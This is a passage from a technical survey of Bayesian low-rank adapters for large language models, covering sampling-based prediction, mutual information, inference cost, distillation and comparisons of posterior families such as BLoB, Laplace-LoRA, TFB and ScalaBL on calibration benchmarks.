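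The experiments use N = 10 weight samples. The predicted answer is the option with the highest average probability across the samples, and that average is the confidence. Setting the noise to zero gives the prediction at the posterior-mean weights, which takes a single forward pass.

Averaging after the softmax gives a different prediction from averaging the logits first. Suppose a question has two options, and four sampled adapters give option A a logit lead of 6, 4, 3 and −1. The average lead is 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.953. The four leads correspond to probabilities of 0.998, 0.982, 0.953 and 0.269, which average 0.80. The softmax is nearly flat at large leads, so a lead of 6 gives only a slightly higher probability than a lead of 3, while the one adapter that gives B the higher probability lowers the average substantially.

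### How far the noise moves the output

Take one adapted layer with input h. Sampling A adds the noise Bu to its output, where u = (Ω ∘ ε)h has r independent entries, and entry k has variance

vₖ = Σⱼ Ωₖⱼ² hⱼ²

This gives the output covariance from section 3, B diag(v) Bᵀ. The usual multiplier α/r = 2 makes it four times as large.

An input gets more noise when its large values fall on features whose weights are uncertain. For example, suppose a rank-1 adapter has two input features, whose weights in A have standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.2. The input (1, 0) gives u a standard deviation of 0.02, while the input (0, 1), which has the same length, gives it 0.2.

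The formula also makes it possible to sample with less computation. *BaLoRA* uses it to draw r noise values per input vector, usually eight, instead of one for each of the 32,768 entries of A. Each output vector still has exactly the right distribution. However, when one sampled A acts on every token in a prompt, the noise at different positions is correlated, and drawing noise separately for each token loses that correlation.

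BaLoRA makes each weight's standard deviation proportional to the size of its mean, with a factor that a small network computes from the input. Inputs that strongly activate A therefore get more spread. Inputs in the null space of A (those that A maps to zero) can still get some, although the paper says they get none. For example, a row (1, 1) maps the input (1, −1) to zero because the two products cancel, but the variances of those products add.

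#### From one layer to the answer

What matters for the prediction is the gap between the answer logits. Let g be the gradient of that gap with respect to the layer's output. For small noise at a single token position, the layer adds this much variance to the gap:

Σₖ vₖ (bₖ · g)²

where bₖ is column k of B. Two inputs with the same v can therefore end up with different spreads, because the answer to one of them is more sensitive to the directions in which the adapter acts.

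On a small dataset, this sensitivity, g, is probably the main reason spread differs between questions. By the rough estimates in the previous section, the standard deviations on Winogrande-small end at about 0.18 almost everywhere, which makes vₖ about 0.18² times the squared length of h. Llama-2 rescales its vectors to a standard length just before the attention matrices, apart from fixed per-feature factors, so the length of h varies little between inputs.

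Wang and colleagues plotted the spread of sampled vectors for a few OpenBookQA questions. They drew ten sets of weights, computed the final-layer vector at the last token for each set, and projected the vectors onto a plane. The vectors scattered more when the answer was wrong. Their average also lay closer to the decision boundary than the vector computed with the posterior mean weights, most clearly for wrong answers. These results are suggestive, but they cover too few questions to show how reliable the pattern is.

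### When sampling only repeats temperature scaling

With two options, the average over sampled weights has a simple approximate form. Suppose the logit gap varies across draws as a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s. The softmax of a gap a is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and its average over a Gaussian has no closed form. The standard probit approximation replaces the logistic curve by the cumulative curve of a Gaussian, Φ(λa), choosing λ² = π/8 so that the two have the same slope at zero. The average of Φ over a Gaussian does have a closed form, and converting back gives

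average probability ≈ 1/(1 + e^(−μ/T)), where T = √(1 + πs²/8)

For μ = 3 and s = 2, T = √2.57 = 1.60. The gap shrinks from 3 to 1.87 and the confidence falls from 0.953 to 0.867. Numerical integration gives 0.870, so the approximation is accurate here.

| Standard deviation of the gap | Average probability at a mean gap of 3 | Equivalent temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.953 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.927 | 1.18 |
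| 2 | 0.867 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.752 | 2.70 |

T is the number that temperature scaling divides the logits by. If s were 2 for every question, ten passes per question would give the same probabilities as one pass with its logits divided by 1.6, apart from sampling noise. Anything sampling adds must therefore come from differences in spread between questions.

A spread that varies only with the gap adds no new information. If s were always half the gap, for instance, the effective gap could never exceed 3.2 and confidence would level off at 0.96. A temperature cannot produce that shape, but a slightly more flexible correction fitted to the same logits could. Sampling adds information only when s differs between questions with the same gap. If two questions both have a gap of 3, but s is 0.5 for a familiar one and 4 for an unfamiliar one, sampling gives them confidences of 0.946 and 0.752. Any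 single temperature would give them the same confidence.

Sampling with equal spread would still have one practical advantage, since it needs no held-out labels. But the effective temperature would then depend on the prior scale, the KL learning rate and the length of training, all of which someone has to choose.

The argument is exact only for two options and Gaussian gaps. With four options, noise can also change how the model divides probability among the wrong answers. Large noise can damage the model's computation, which shifts the average gap as well as widening the spread of gaps.

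### Entropy and mutual information

A single confidence value mixes label noise with weight uncertainty, and the N separate sets of probabilities make it possible to split them. Start with the entropy of the averaged prediction p̄, called the predictive entropy:

H(p̄) = −Σ_c p̄_c ln p̄_c

where c runs over the options. It is zero when the model is certain and ln 2 = 0.69 when two options are equally likely. Next, compute the entropy of each sampled model's own prediction pₙ and average these. The difference is the mutual information between the answer and the weights:

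MI = H(p̄) − (1/N) Σₙ H(pₙ)

Samplawski and colleagues use this quantity to choose which examples to label next. It is zero when all the sampled models give the same probabilities, even if those probabilities are nearly uniform. It is large when each model gives one answer a high probability but that answer differs between models. The table shows three questions with two options each.

| Probability of option A over ten draws | Average | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of single draws | Mutual information |
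|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 in every draw | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.95 in five, 0.45 in five | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 in seven, 0.02 in three | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Accuracy, NLL, ECE and predictive entropy do not distinguish between these three questions, and a deterministic model can also produce predictive entropy. Only the last column requires several sets of weights, and adjusting the temperature cannot produce its values.

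How far to trust the mutual information depends on q. If the standard deviations of q mostly reflect the prior scale and the length of training, as they seem to in BLoB, the mutual information measures how easily noise of a preset size changes the answer. That may still be a useful signal, since answers that change easily are plausibly less reliable, but it is a weaker claim than saying that the mutual information measures what the data leave undetermined.

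### How many draws are enough

In the example with a mean gap of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the probability varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.19. Averaging ten draws gives a standard error of 0.06, and averaging 40 halves it.

This error raises NLL even though the estimated probability is too high as often as it is too low. If the full average would give the correct option a probability of 0.2 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the expected loss is 1.75 rather than 1.61, because an underestimate adds more loss than an equal overestimate removes. Finite sampling also makes the estimated mutual information too small. At N = 1 the estimate is always zero, and at N = 10 it is roughly a tenth too low.

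Wang and colleagues compared five and ten draws on Llama-2-7B.

| Task | Accuracy (%), N = 5 | Accuracy (%), N = 10 | ECE (%), N = 5 | ECE (%), N = 10 | NLL, N = 5 | NLL, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 66.3 | 69.1 | 10.9 | 9.4 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ARC-Challenge | 67.3 | 68.8 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.7 | 85.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Winogrande-medium | 72.9 | 73.7 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
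| OpenBookQA | 81.8 | 81.5 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| BoolQ | 86.5 | 87.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

NLL fell on every task, and accuracy rose on five of the six. With few draws, leftover noise can flip nearly tied answers, which probably explains the lower accuracy at N = 5. Wang and colleagues also tried up to 160 draws on Winogrande-small and found that the uncertainty estimates improved with more draws. They recommend ten as a compromise between quality and computation.

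### What N passes cost

As expected, BLoB with ten weight samples (N = 10) took about ten times as long to test as plain LoRA. Wang and colleagues timed both methods on two NVIDIA A100 graphics cards, and BLoB was 9 to 11 times slower across the six tasks. The Winogrande-small test took 17 seconds with LoRA and 193 seconds with BLoB, while BoolQ, which has long passages, took 58 and 627 seconds. Peak memory was about 14 gigabytes for both methods.

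Samplawski and colleagues measured the same two quantities on Qwen3, Alibaba's open-weight model family, at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Nearly all the sampling methods had the same peak memory as a single plain adapter, because the software runs the draws one after another. All the sampling methods were much slower than single-pass methods, and none was significantly faster than the others. Running the draws in parallel would save time but require working memory for each extra draw.

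The ratio is so close to N because the first adapted layer is also the first layer of the model. New noise there changes the input to every later layer, so the software cannot reuse any computation from the previous draw. With random weights only in the last layer, the rest of the model would run once and only that layer would run N times. Samplawski and colleagues' software supports this, though their experiments randomise the adapters throughout the model.

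### Replacing N passes with one

The alternative that needs the least compute is to predict with the posterior mean. Adding BM into W₀ before deployment lets the model run as fast as it did before fine-tuning. This prediction still benefits from training with noise, but it discards the posterior's spread.

Distillation trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). *Dist2ill* (Zhao, Tsang and colleagues, 2025) used BLoB on Llama-3.1-8B as the teacher. It stored the teacher's averaged probabilities for the training questions and trained a deterministic student to match them by minimising the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution to the student's. Matching the full distribution from the start could be unstable, so the loss first emphasises the teacher's most likely answer and moves gradually to the whole distribution. Small datasets also gave the student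 too few questions, so Zhao and colleagues added paraphrased versions.

| Prediction on the six tasks | Passes per question | Average ECE (%) | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLoB, sampled weights | 10 | 4.6 | 0.39 |
| BLoB, posterior means | 1 | 9.1 | 0.49 |
| Distilled student | 1 | 4.3 | 0.38 |

The student had a lower ECE than its teacher on every task except ARC-Easy, where its ECE was 4.5% and the teacher's was 2.7%. On questions like the training data, a network with fixed weights can therefore learn where the averaged prediction should be less confident, and the ten passes are needed only to produce the training targets. It is unclear how much of this goes beyond a global correction, because the comparison includes no temperature-scaled adapter. The student also gives only one set of probabilities, so mutual information cannot be calculated from its output.

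In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025) tried to recover that second quantity. They distilled multi-pass teachers into two kinds of LoRA student, one with an ordinary softmax output and one that outputs a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities. With two options, a Dirichlet with parameters (1, 1) makes every probability between 0 and 1 equally likely, while (50, 50) concentrates near 0.5. Both average 0.5, but the mutual information, which a formula gives without sampling, is 0.19 in the first case and 0.005 in the second. Nemani and colleagues report that single-pass students can perform comparably to their teachers on classification tasks, in both prediction and uncertainty. A Dirichlet student still only imitates its teacher's disagreement, and nothing guarantees more disagreement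 on inputs unlike its training data.

### Averaging over generated text

Averaging the probability of a multiple-choice answer is simple because the answer is one token. A generated answer has many tokens, and its probability can be averaged in two ways that give different results.

The probability that a model assigns to a whole answer is the product of its next-token probabilities. Sequence-level averaging computes this product for each sampled model and then averages the products. Token-level averaging averages the next-token probabilities at every step and then multiplies the averages. Suppose one sampled model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each token of a two-token answer, and another assigns 0.1 to each. The sequence-level probability is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, and the token-level probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

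Sequence-level averaging follows the Bayesian formula, which assumes that one setting of the weights generates the entire answer. Averaging token by token gives the same result only if models that predicted the earlier tokens well get more weight. After the first token, the first model's share rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The second token then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the sequence has a probability of 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, the same as with sequence-level averaging. Plain token-level averaging skips this update, as though new weights were drawn at every step.

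*TokUR* (2025) adopts that simplification deliberately, on the grounds that the joint version does not fit how language models generate text. For each token, it computes the entropy of the averaged next-token distribution and subtracts the average entropy under the sampled weights, which gives a mutual information. It then combines the token values into a score for the whole response.

#### Choosing an answer from several models

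Sequence-level averaging is difficult in practice because two sampled answers rarely match word for word, so nearly every answer appears once. In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) address this with minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older technique from machine translation. It generates a set of answers, scores each one's similarity to all the others, and returns the answer with the highest total. To include weight uncertainty, they generate the answers from several models drawn from the posterior.

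The method can compare all the answers in one pool or only those from the same model. With four models and eight answers each, pooling takes 32² = 1,024 comparisons, and comparing within each model takes 4 × 8² = 256. Neither version needs access to the models' probabilities, unlike token-level averaging, which also works best with all the sampled models on one graphics card.

Daheim and colleagues used IVON to train LoRA adapters for Gemma-2B, Google's two-billion-weight model, and decoded with four sampled models, keeping the number of comparisons the same as for a single model. On English–German translation, pooling answers from sampled weights gave a BLEU score of 20.9, compared with 19.7 for the posterior means and 19.9 for an AdamW adapter. BLEU measures word overlap with a reference translation. Results were similar on Turkish–English translation and a data-to-text task. On two summarisation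 tasks, sampling beat the posterior means but did not improve on AdamW in the main word-overlap score, with 33.4 against AdamW's 33.6 on one task and 46.4 against 46.5 on the other.

Results were better when the sampled models produced more varied outputs. For small translation models trained from scratch, combining models sampled from a single Gaussian did not consistently beat one model with the same compute, but combining separately trained models did. Daheim and colleagues suggest that an adapter's smaller set of weights makes the posterior easier to learn.

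#### Mathematics and code

Cong and colleagues applied the pooled version to Qwen-2.5-3B on school mathematics problems from GSM8K and short Python programming tasks from CoNaLa. Every method produced 32 outputs per problem. With AdamW and IVON's posterior means, all 32 came from one model, while with sampled IVON, eight came from each of four models. On GSM8K, two outputs count as similar only if their final numbers match, so the method amounts to a majority vote.

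| Method | GSM8K accuracy (%) | CodeBLEU | Syntax match | Data-flow match | CodeBERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 66.87 | 28.73 | 40.55 | 40.97 | 87.89 |
| IVON, posterior means | 68.31 | 28.50 | 41.23 | 40.80 | 87.34 |
| IVON, four sampled models | 68.69 | 28.45 | 41.19 | 41.05 | 87.65 |

No method is consistently best on the four code columns, which measure similarity to a reference solution. On GSM8K, most of the gain over AdamW comes from training with IVON. Sampling the weights adds 0.4 points, or about five of the 1,319 test problems.

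The gain from IVON, with the pruning described in the previous section, grew to 3.7% when Cong and colleagues sampled more models, drawing 512 outputs from 64 models. Sampling weights adds little computation here because a majority vote needs many outputs anyway. The main extra work is processing the prompt once for each sampled model.

These are gains in accuracy, not calibration. Calibrated confidence on such problems may not require a distribution over weights. Zhao and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each of 500 competition mathematics problems from the ordinary Qwen3-4B and used the share that agreed on an answer as the confidence, which gave an ECE of 3.2%. The pattern held for eight models from three families, with ECE mostly falling below 10% once there were enough samples. A variational adapter for generated answers would have to improve on that baseline, and the GSM8K experiments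 with IVON did not test this.

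## Other posteriors over the same adapters

BLoB and IVON both treat the weights of an adapter as independent. The resulting posterior takes little memory, but the independence assumption is wrong whenever the data make the weights depend on each other. Several other methods put a different distribution on the same adapter. Some model correlations between weights, and others need far fewer parameters than BLoB.

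### What independence loses

In the example from section 2, the posterior over two weights has standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the best mean-field q gives each weight a standard deviation of only 0.44. The number follows from the KL divergence. Write Λ for the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the posterior covariance. If the means are right, the divergence of a factorised q from the posterior is, up to a constant,

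½ Σᵢ (Λᵢᵢ σᵢ² − ln σᵢ²)

and it is smallest at σᵢ² = 1/Λᵢᵢ. For two weights with unit variance and correlation ρ, Λᵢᵢ is 1/(1 − ρ²), so

σᵢ² = 1 − ρ²

At ρ = 0.9 this is 0.19, so each weight keeps 19% of its true variance, which is the variance that remains once the other weight is fixed. The other 81% comes from uncertainty about the other weight, which a factorised q leaves out. Each weight keeps 75% of its variance at a correlation of 0.5 and 2% at 0.99. The loss is somewhat worse with more weights. Among ten weights with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, each keeps 11%.

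Adapter weights are likely to be correlated in the posterior. If two input features nearly always rise and fall together, the training data determine the sum of their weights but hardly constrain the difference, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount has almost no effect on the predictions. A factorised q then gives each weight a narrow distribution, even though the data don't determine either weight on its own.

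### The choice of basis

A mean-field posterior also depends on an arbitrary choice. For any rotation R of the r rank components,

BA = (BRᵀ)(RA)

so the factors BRᵀ and RA describe exactly the same model as B and A. A statement that the entries of A are independent is generally false for the entries of RA.

Suppose the two correlated weights above, a₁ and a₂, form one column of A in a rank-2 adapter. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives u = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and v = (a₁ − a₂)/√2, the two directions in section 4's table. Because u and v are uncorrelated, a factorised Gaussian on them matches the posterior exactly. A factorised Gaussian on a₁ and a₂ gives u only a tenth of its posterior variance, even though the model and data are the same.

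A method that adds noise to a finished adapter keeps whatever basis training ended in. BLoB can in principle avoid this because it also trains B. Its prior on A is unchanged by rotation of the rank components, so training can rotate them towards a basis in which the factorised q fits better. But the same rotation applies to all 4,096 columns of A, so it helps fully only if the rank components are correlated in the same way in every column. Rotation also cannot remove correlations between columns, which correspond to different input features. BLoB cannot represent those correlations in any basis, because no parameter in B is tied to a single input feature.

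If every standard deviation in A is equal, the basis makes no difference, because the noise is the same in every direction. By the estimates in section 4, BLoB's standard deviations are nearly equal on small datasets, so the choice of basis probably matters less in practice than in theory.

### Kronecker-factored curvature

Laplace-LoRA keeps correlations between input features. The precision matrix of its Gaussian posterior is the curvature of the training loss at the trained weights plus the prior precision. For six million adapter weights, the full curvature matrix would have 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore correlations between weights in different adapter matrices and approximate the curvature for each adapter matrix by a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the loss gradients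 at its output vary together.

For a matrix A of size 8 × 4096, the output factor is 8 × 8 and the input factor is 4096 × 4096. The input factor is as large as the frozen weight matrix, so storing it in full would cancel LoRA's memory saving. The method instead stores a low-rank approximation of it, built up batch by batch.

Prediction also works differently than in BLoB. Under the linear approximation described in section 3, the answer logits are Gaussian with covariance JᵀΣJ, where Σ is the posterior covariance of the weights and J holds the gradients of the logits. The software draws logits from this Gaussian and averages the softmax outputs, so extra draws need no further passes through the model. However, each test question requires backpropagation through the model. Computing the curvature once adds about 1% to training time and 1–5% to memory. *Bayesian-LoRA* reports that prediction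 takes 4.4 times as long as with a plain adapter.

#### A direct test of correlations

Yang and colleagues also ran a version that keeps only the diagonal of the curvature. It gives each weight the variance 1/Λᵢᵢ, which is the mean-field answer derived above. Both versions are centered on the same trained weights, so comparing them isolates the effect of correlations better than comparing two separately trained methods. The table shows test NLL on Llama-2-7B. The two columns without held-out data use the prior precision with the highest approximate evidence on the training set. The other two use a prior precision tuned on a held-out fifth of the training examples.

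| Task | Kronecker, no held-out data | Diagonal, no held-out data | Kronecker, held-out data | Diagonal, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Winogrande-medium | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| BoolQ | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

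Without held-out data, the Kronecker version is better on five of the six tasks, and its advantage is much larger in calibration than in NLL. Its ECE averages 5.1%, against 14.6% for the diagonal version. On BoolQ the diagonal version has an ECE of 17.0%, four times that of plain fine-tuning. Its accuracy there is 86.1%, so overconfidence alone would require an average confidence above 100%. At least part of the error must be underconfidence, which fits Odgers and colleagues' finding that mean-field posteriors overstate the predictive variance on familiar inputs.

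With held-out data the difference nearly disappears, and the two versions are within 0.01 of each other in NLL on every task. Yang and colleagues' results support the claim that correlations help to choose the amount of noise when there are no labels to tune it on. They draw a broader conclusion from the diagonal results, that modelling correlations is important.

#### Only the last layer

Making only the last layer random, an option mentioned in section 5, takes less compute. Variational last layers use this idea, and the Laplace experiments include a version of it. Without held-out data, restricting the posterior to the adapter on the output layer gave an NLL of 0.98 on Winogrande-small and 1.45 on Winogrande-medium, compared with 0.60 and 0.63 for the posterior over all layers. Yang and colleagues found that almost all of the spread in the logits came from the earlier layers.

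When tuned on held-out data, the last-layer version nearly caught up, at 0.68 and 0.56 against 0.66 and 0.55. The tuning worked by making the last layer far more uncertain than the data imply, to make up for uncertainty missing from the rest of the model. That may be enough for calibration on familiar questions, but the spread no longer measures how uncertain the last layer is given the training data.

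### One noise scale for the whole adapter

If correlations matter little after tuning, perhaps the individual variances do not matter much either. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, reduced the posterior to a single number, σ_q, shared by all layers. Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) takes a finished adapter and proceeds as follows:

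1. Decompose B into U diag(d) Vᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and d holds the singular values.
2. Rotate the rank components, so that B becomes U diag(d) and A becomes VᵀA.
3. Give every entry in row k of the new A a standard deviation of σ_q/dₖ.
4. Find the largest σ_q that changes the NLL on 500 training examples by no more than 0.3%, using at most five rounds of binary search.

Dividing by dₖ cancels the stretching that B applies, so each column of the full weight matrix receives noise of size σ_q in every direction the adapter can reach and none in the others. The result does not depend on the adapter's basis after training.

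Shi and colleagues prove that, if the loss curves upwards near zero noise, this search has the same solution as variational inference with some weight on the KL term. The theorem is weaker than it sounds because its prior is centred on the trained weights, so it already depends on the data, and because the KL weight depends on the 0.3% tolerance, which they chose by hand.

The search needs no gradients. On one A100 graphics card with a batch size of four, it took about 1,200 to 1,450 seconds on every task. Five passes of LoRA training took 338 seconds on Winogrande-small and 6,489 on BoolQ. The search starts from a trained adapter, so its time adds to the training time. Prediction still takes ten passes.

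The averages below are over the six tasks on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Adapter means | Noise at test time | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | None | 0.73 |
| Plain LoRA | One scale (TFB) | 0.55 |
| BLoB | None | 0.49 |
| BLoB | One scale (TFB) | 0.39 |
| BLoB | BLoB's learned standard deviations | 0.39 |

BLoB's roughly two million learned standard deviations do no better than a single scale found by search. This is expected if, as argued in section 4, the KL term and the length of training determine most of them. BLoB's means without any noise beat the plain adapter with noise, so most of BLoB's advantage on these tasks comes from training under noise rather than from sampling afterwards.

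Shi and colleagues also varied the shape of the noise around BLoB's means. One variant gave every entry of A the same standard deviation, without the correction for d. Another added independent noise to every entry of the full weight matrix, including in directions the adapter cannot change. Average NLL was 0.385 for the original method, 0.387 with equal standard deviations and 0.398 with full-matrix noise, and ECE was 4.4%, 4.7% and 5.3% respectively. Both variants were about 0.7 points less accurate than the original. The shape of the noise had a small effect compared with the 0.10 improvement in NLL from adding any of the three kinds of noise.

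The paper has the same first two authors as BLoB, in the opposite order. They had an interest in showing that the new method works, but no obvious reason to understate BLoB's performance.

### Noise on the rank components

ScalaBL puts the randomness between the two factors. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, write the adapted weights as

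W = W₀ + B diag(s) A

where s is a vector of r random numbers with a factorised Gaussian posterior. A and B have single values. Each layer needs r means and r standard deviations, whatever the width of the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, with adapters on 57 matrices, that makes 57 × 16 = 912 extra parameters, compared with about 1.6 million for BLoB. On Qwen2.5-32B the figures are 2,064 and about 5.2 million.

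ScalaBL has only 456 random numbers in the whole 7B model, so its KL term is much closer in size to the likelihood term than in section 2. With zero means and a standard deviation of 0.01, the KL from a standard Gaussian prior is about 1,900 nats, compared with 8.6 million for the larger posterior over A. The smaller figure is within a factor of a few of what 640 questions can contribute to the log-likelihood. ScalaBL still uses BLoB's schedule for the KL term, with a maximum weight of 0.1. It drops flipout, which had no noticeable effect.

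The posterior is factorised over s but not over the weights. Each random number scales a whole row of A, so all 3,584 entries of that row grow and shrink together. For an input h, the noise in the output is

Σₖ bₖ σₖ εₖ (aₖ · h)

where aₖ is row k of A, bₖ is column k of B, and σₖ is the standard deviation of sₖ. An input that the adapter ignores therefore gets no noise at all, whereas BLoB can still assign it some. This seems a drawback for detecting unfamiliar inputs, though real inputs will seldom be exactly orthogonal to every row.

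In its own paper's tests on Qwen2.5-7B, ScalaBL comes out slightly behind BLoB.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Average ECE (%) | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 87.9 | 10.1 | 0.88 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes | 87.9 | 10.0 | 0.84 |
| Ensemble of three | 88.2 | 9.0 | 0.60 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 86.6 | 15.5 | 0.47 |
| BLoB | 88.0 | 3.7 | 0.29 |
| ScalaBL | 87.6 | 4.0 | 0.30 |

The ScalaBL paper reports slightly worse results for its own method than for BLoB, which makes that finding fairly believable. The case for ScalaBL is that it uses fewer parameters, since it predicts no better than BLoB and takes the same time to do so. The comparison is less clear on Qwen2.5-32B, where BLoB averaged an NLL of 0.25, the ensemble 0.26 and ScalaBL 0.27. Plain LoRA was already down to 0.38 on this larger model, so there was less overconfidence to remove.

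In the Laplace row, ECE was 37.9% and 33.8% on the two ARC tasks but below BLoB's on OpenBookQA and BoolQ. Accuracy on the ARC tasks was 85% and 95%, so calibration errors that large must come from underconfidence. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues traced a similar failure on news classification to a prior that was far too wide.

#### Masks and dropout

A mask randomly keeps or drops each rank component instead of scaling it by a Gaussian number, with r probabilities to learn per layer. At rank 8, a layer has only 2⁸ = 256 possible versions, each an ordinary adapter of rank 8 or lower. This posterior can represent uncertainty about whether a direction is needed, but not about what the direction should be.

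Ordinary Monte Carlo dropout uses a fixed rate, and the table shows that this does little for an adapter. Variational dropout, proposed by Kingma and colleagues, learns the amount of noise instead. It multiplies each weight by Gaussian noise with mean 1 and variance α, so a weight with mean m has standard deviation √α·|m|. A whole layer can share one α, which adds very few parameters. However, a weight near zero must then also be nearly certain, even though with a small dataset many weights are near zero only because training has not moved them.

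### Noise that depends on the input

BaLoRA's input-dependent noise, described in section 5, extends variational dropout. C-LoRA also makes its distribution depend on the input. Both change the meaning of the posterior. Under Bayes' rule, one distribution over the weights applies to every input, and some predictions are less certain because they are more sensitive to the weights. With input-dependent noise, a network predicts the uncertainty directly, and its uncertainty estimate for an unfamiliar input is itself an extrapolation.

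*Bayesian-LoRA* lists C-LoRA's results on Llama-2-7B with ten weight samples. Compared with BLoB's published numbers on the same model and tasks, C-LoRA has a lower average ECE (4.9% against 5.1%) and a higher average NLL (0.58 against 0.53). Its accuracy is lower on all six tasks, by 1.0 to 3.3 points. The results come from different training runs and set-ups, so small differences mean little, but the comparison does not suggest that conditioning the noise on the input helps on questions like the training data.

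### Inducing variables and flows

*Bayesian-LoRA*, published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, has the most elaborate posterior of the group. It borrows a technique from Gaussian processes, in which a small set of "inducing" variables summarises a much larger random object. In each adapted layer, A and B each get a random 9 × 9 matrix U. Learned projection matrices expand U to full size, and a small amount of added Gaussian noise accounts for the variation the expansion misses. All the entries of A depend on the same 81 numbers, so they are strongly correlated under the posterior.

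The method draws U from a factorised Gaussian and passes it through a normalising flow, a learned invertible function, so the distribution of U need not be Gaussian. Because the function is invertible, the density of the result has a formula, and training can estimate the KL term from samples.

The method has 4.9 million trainable parameters, compared with 4.48 million for plain LoRA. Training takes 1.23 times as long, and prediction with four weight samples takes 2.8 times as long.

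| Task | Accuracy (%), Bayesian-LoRA | Accuracy (%), BLoB | ECE (%), Bayesian-LoRA | ECE (%), BLoB | NLL, Bayesian-LoRA | NLL, BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 70.9 | 69.1 | 4.9 | 9.4 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| ARC-Challenge | 68.9 | 68.8 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| ARC-Easy | 85.9 | 85.6 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Winogrande-medium | 74.3 | 73.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| OpenBookQA | 81.6 | 81.5 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
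| BoolQ | 86.1 | 87.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The two methods have almost the same average ECE (5.0% against 5.1%), but BLoB has the lower average NLL (0.53 against 0.56). On Winogrande-small, the new method has a much lower ECE, but its NLL of 0.79 is worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%. This suggests that it makes a few very confident mistakes, which barely affect ECE.

The methods were also trained with different settings. The BLoB numbers come from Wang and colleagues, and most of the other baselines come from Yang and colleagues. The new method used a different learning rate, early stopping on validation NLL, and label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence on its own because it trains the model to put slightly less than 100% on the right answer. A check on OpenBookQA suggests that these settings do not explain all of the improvement. With the noise almost switched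 off and no flow, the method had an ECE of 9.8% and an NLL of 0.70, nearly identical to the plain baseline. With the noise and the flow, ECE fell to 5.7% and NLL to 0.49.

A second experiment on OpenBookQA removed only the flow. Accuracy fell from 81.6% to 79.0% and NLL rose from 0.49 to 0.58, but ECE barely changed, at 5.8% against 5.7%. The more flexible posterior seems to have helped the model fit the task without visibly affecting calibration.

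The method did best on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, where the models wrote out their reasoning.

| Model | Method | NLL | ECE (%) | Answer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Plain fine-tuning | 2.17 | 12.2 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BLoB | 1.21 | 8.4 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Laplace-LoRA | 0.81 | 7.1 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Bayesian-LoRA | 0.51 | 5.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | Plain fine-tuning | 1.10 | 9.0 | 61.8 |
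| Qwen3-30B | BLoB | 0.99 | 7.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Laplace-LoRA | 0.90 | 7.1 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | Bayesian-LoRA | 0.72 | 6.3 | 61.9 |

Here both posteriors with correlations beat BLoB in NLL and ECE, and neither lost accuracy relative to plain fine-tuning. These metrics cover the written reasoning as well as the final answer, so they do not measure whether a user can trust the answer. BLoB's hyperparameters come from short multiple-choice tasks, and its lower accuracy here suggests too much noise. The result is still the best evidence for a richer posterior, and an independent group should replicate it.

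### Sampling without a formula for q

Every method so far picks a family of distributions and finds the best member. Langevin sampling avoids that choice. It adds noise to gradient steps,

θ ← θ + (η/2) ∇ log P(θ | D) + √η · ξ

where η is the step size and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. With small steps and enough of them, the weights visited along the way are draws from the true posterior, correlations included. Averaging predictions over ten saved copies of a six-million-weight adapter means storing 60 million numbers, whereas BLoB stores about eight million.

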